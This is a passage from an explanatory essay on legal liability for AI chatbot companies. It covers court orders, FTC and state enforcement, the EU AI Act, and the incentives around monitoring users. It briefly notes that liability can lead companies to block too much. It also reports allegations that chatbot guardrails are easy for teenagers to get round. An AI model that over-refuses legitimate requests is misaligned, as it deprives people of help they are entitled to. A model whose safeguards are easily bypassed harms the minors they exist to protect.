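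The public may soon be able to check some of this. Bot Mutiny reports that on 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep all the quoted conversations sealed. She allowed the parties to black out only instructions for making weapons and references to third parties. The lawyers are still negotiating over the complete logs.

A person in danger can also ask a court to keep a user banned. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended for about three weeks, until a further hearing. Such an order is narrow and quick, and it doesn't require anyone to prove who caused a past injury. But the woman had to know that he was using ChatGPT, and he could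 open another account or use a different chatbot.

### When a company promises safeguards it doesn't deliver

Regulators can act without waiting for a victim to sue. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive and unfair business practices. A company deceives customers if it makes a misleading claim that matters to their decisions, so a false statement about its safeguards can break the law even if no law required those safeguards.

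In 2024 the FTC accused the company behind NGL, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, of falsely advertising that its AI moderation filtered out bullying. The company agreed to pay $5 million and to stop offering the app to minors. The users who sent bullying messages were breaking NGL's rules, but that was no defence to the charge that the company had misled its customers about stopping them.

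The ban on unfair practices can apply even to a company that promised nothing. The FTC must show that a practice causes substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that the practice's benefits don't outweigh it. The second condition again raises the question of whether to blame the user. An adult fraudster can choose not to commit fraud, but a child may not be able to avoid a harmful conversation, and the fraudster's victim has no control over the chatbot.

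In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the agency had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the agency has found a violation. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair practice. It first has to obtain an order, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of that order.

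State attorneys general make a similar argument. On 14 October eight of them sued OpenAI separately, and Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix describe the main charge as making unfounded claims, especially to parents, that harmful products were safe. The complaints also say that some guardrails are easy to circumvent. Both claims remain allegations. If a company has told parents that a product is safe for teenagers, the ease with which a teenager gets past a safeguard becomes evidence against the company.

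A company can comply with deception law simply by promising less, but the EU's AI Act imposes duties that don't depend on what a company has advertised. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. All providers of such models must document them, and those with the most powerful models must also test them against attacks, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can evaluate a model, restrict it or order its withdrawal. It can also fine the provider up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

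The Act doesn't oblige a provider to enforce its whole usage policy, as Klyman noted, but a provider that must reduce the risk of biological attacks can't rely on a written ban. The duty covers large-scale risks, so it offers little to someone a user has harassed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help some individuals. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly includes software, and requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use. Companies can't exclude this liability in their terms, but a court may reduce the compensation if the injured person was partly at fault.

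### Does liability discourage companies from looking?

If a user's breach of the terms were a complete defence for the company, the company would have a reason to write long lists of prohibitions and little financial reason to enforce them. Liability for bad design encourages companies to test their systems and keep records of the tests. A National Law Review article predicts that well-documented safety testing will put a company in a much better position in court. But plaintiffs can demand the same records, so an employee who writes down a worry may create evidence against the employer. Liability can also lead companies to block too much, because a patient who didn't get a useful answer rarely sues.

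A duty that begins only when a company detects a violation has a more specific danger, because the company can avoid it by not looking. Suppose that ten users of a chatbot will each attack someone within a year, and that each attack would cost a liable company 20 million dollars. One company doesn't monitor its users, so all ten attacks happen. Another detects six of the ten users and reports them, and the police stop three. Seven attacks remain, three of them by users the company had detected. The numbers are invented, but they show how strongly the legal rule affects the result:

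| The company is liable for | Cost without monitoring | Cost with monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| attacks by users it had detected | 0 | 60 million dollars |
| all attacks by its users | 200 million dollars | 140 million dollars |
| attacks it carelessly failed to detect or report | up to 200 million dollars | 0, if it was careful |

Under the rule in the top row, the company that prevented three attacks pays 60 million dollars and the company that prevented none pays nothing. Making companies liable for every attack removes this reward for ignorance, but they would also pay for attacks that nobody could have predicted. Liability for carelessness gives the best incentive in theory, but a jury that knows an attack took place may find almost any decision not to call the police careless.

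American courts and Congress have dealt with this problem before. In 1991 a court protected the online service CompuServe, which didn't review what it carried, from liability. Four years later, a New York court held its competitor Prodigy responsible for a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 partly so that companies would not face more liability for moderating users' posts than for ignoring them.

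The rules on child abuse images suggest that a duty to report needn't stop companies from searching. American law requires online services to report such images once they know of them, but doesn't require them to search. Anthropic and OpenAI search anyway. These rules are only a partial guide to reporting planned violence, because the law also protects companies from most lawsuits over the reports they make, and an abuse image is usually much easier to recognise than a plan for violence.

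Companies also face lawsuits for reviewing users' conversations. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI had misled them about privacy, because "strangers" at outside companies reviewed millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). If a company risks a lawsuit whenever it misses a threat, but not when it reports a harmless user to the police, it will report too many people. Privacy claims counter that incentive, though they don't necessarily produce a sensible balance.

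Legislators could reduce both risks by specifying how quickly a provider must have a person review a serious flag, what evidence justifies a referral, and how long the provider may keep the messages. A provider that followed these rules in good faith could be protected from lawsuits over its decision to call the police or not. The protection should not cover harmful help from the chatbot, since the company controls that through its design. It should also depend on adequate monitoring, or companies could still benefit from monitoring less.
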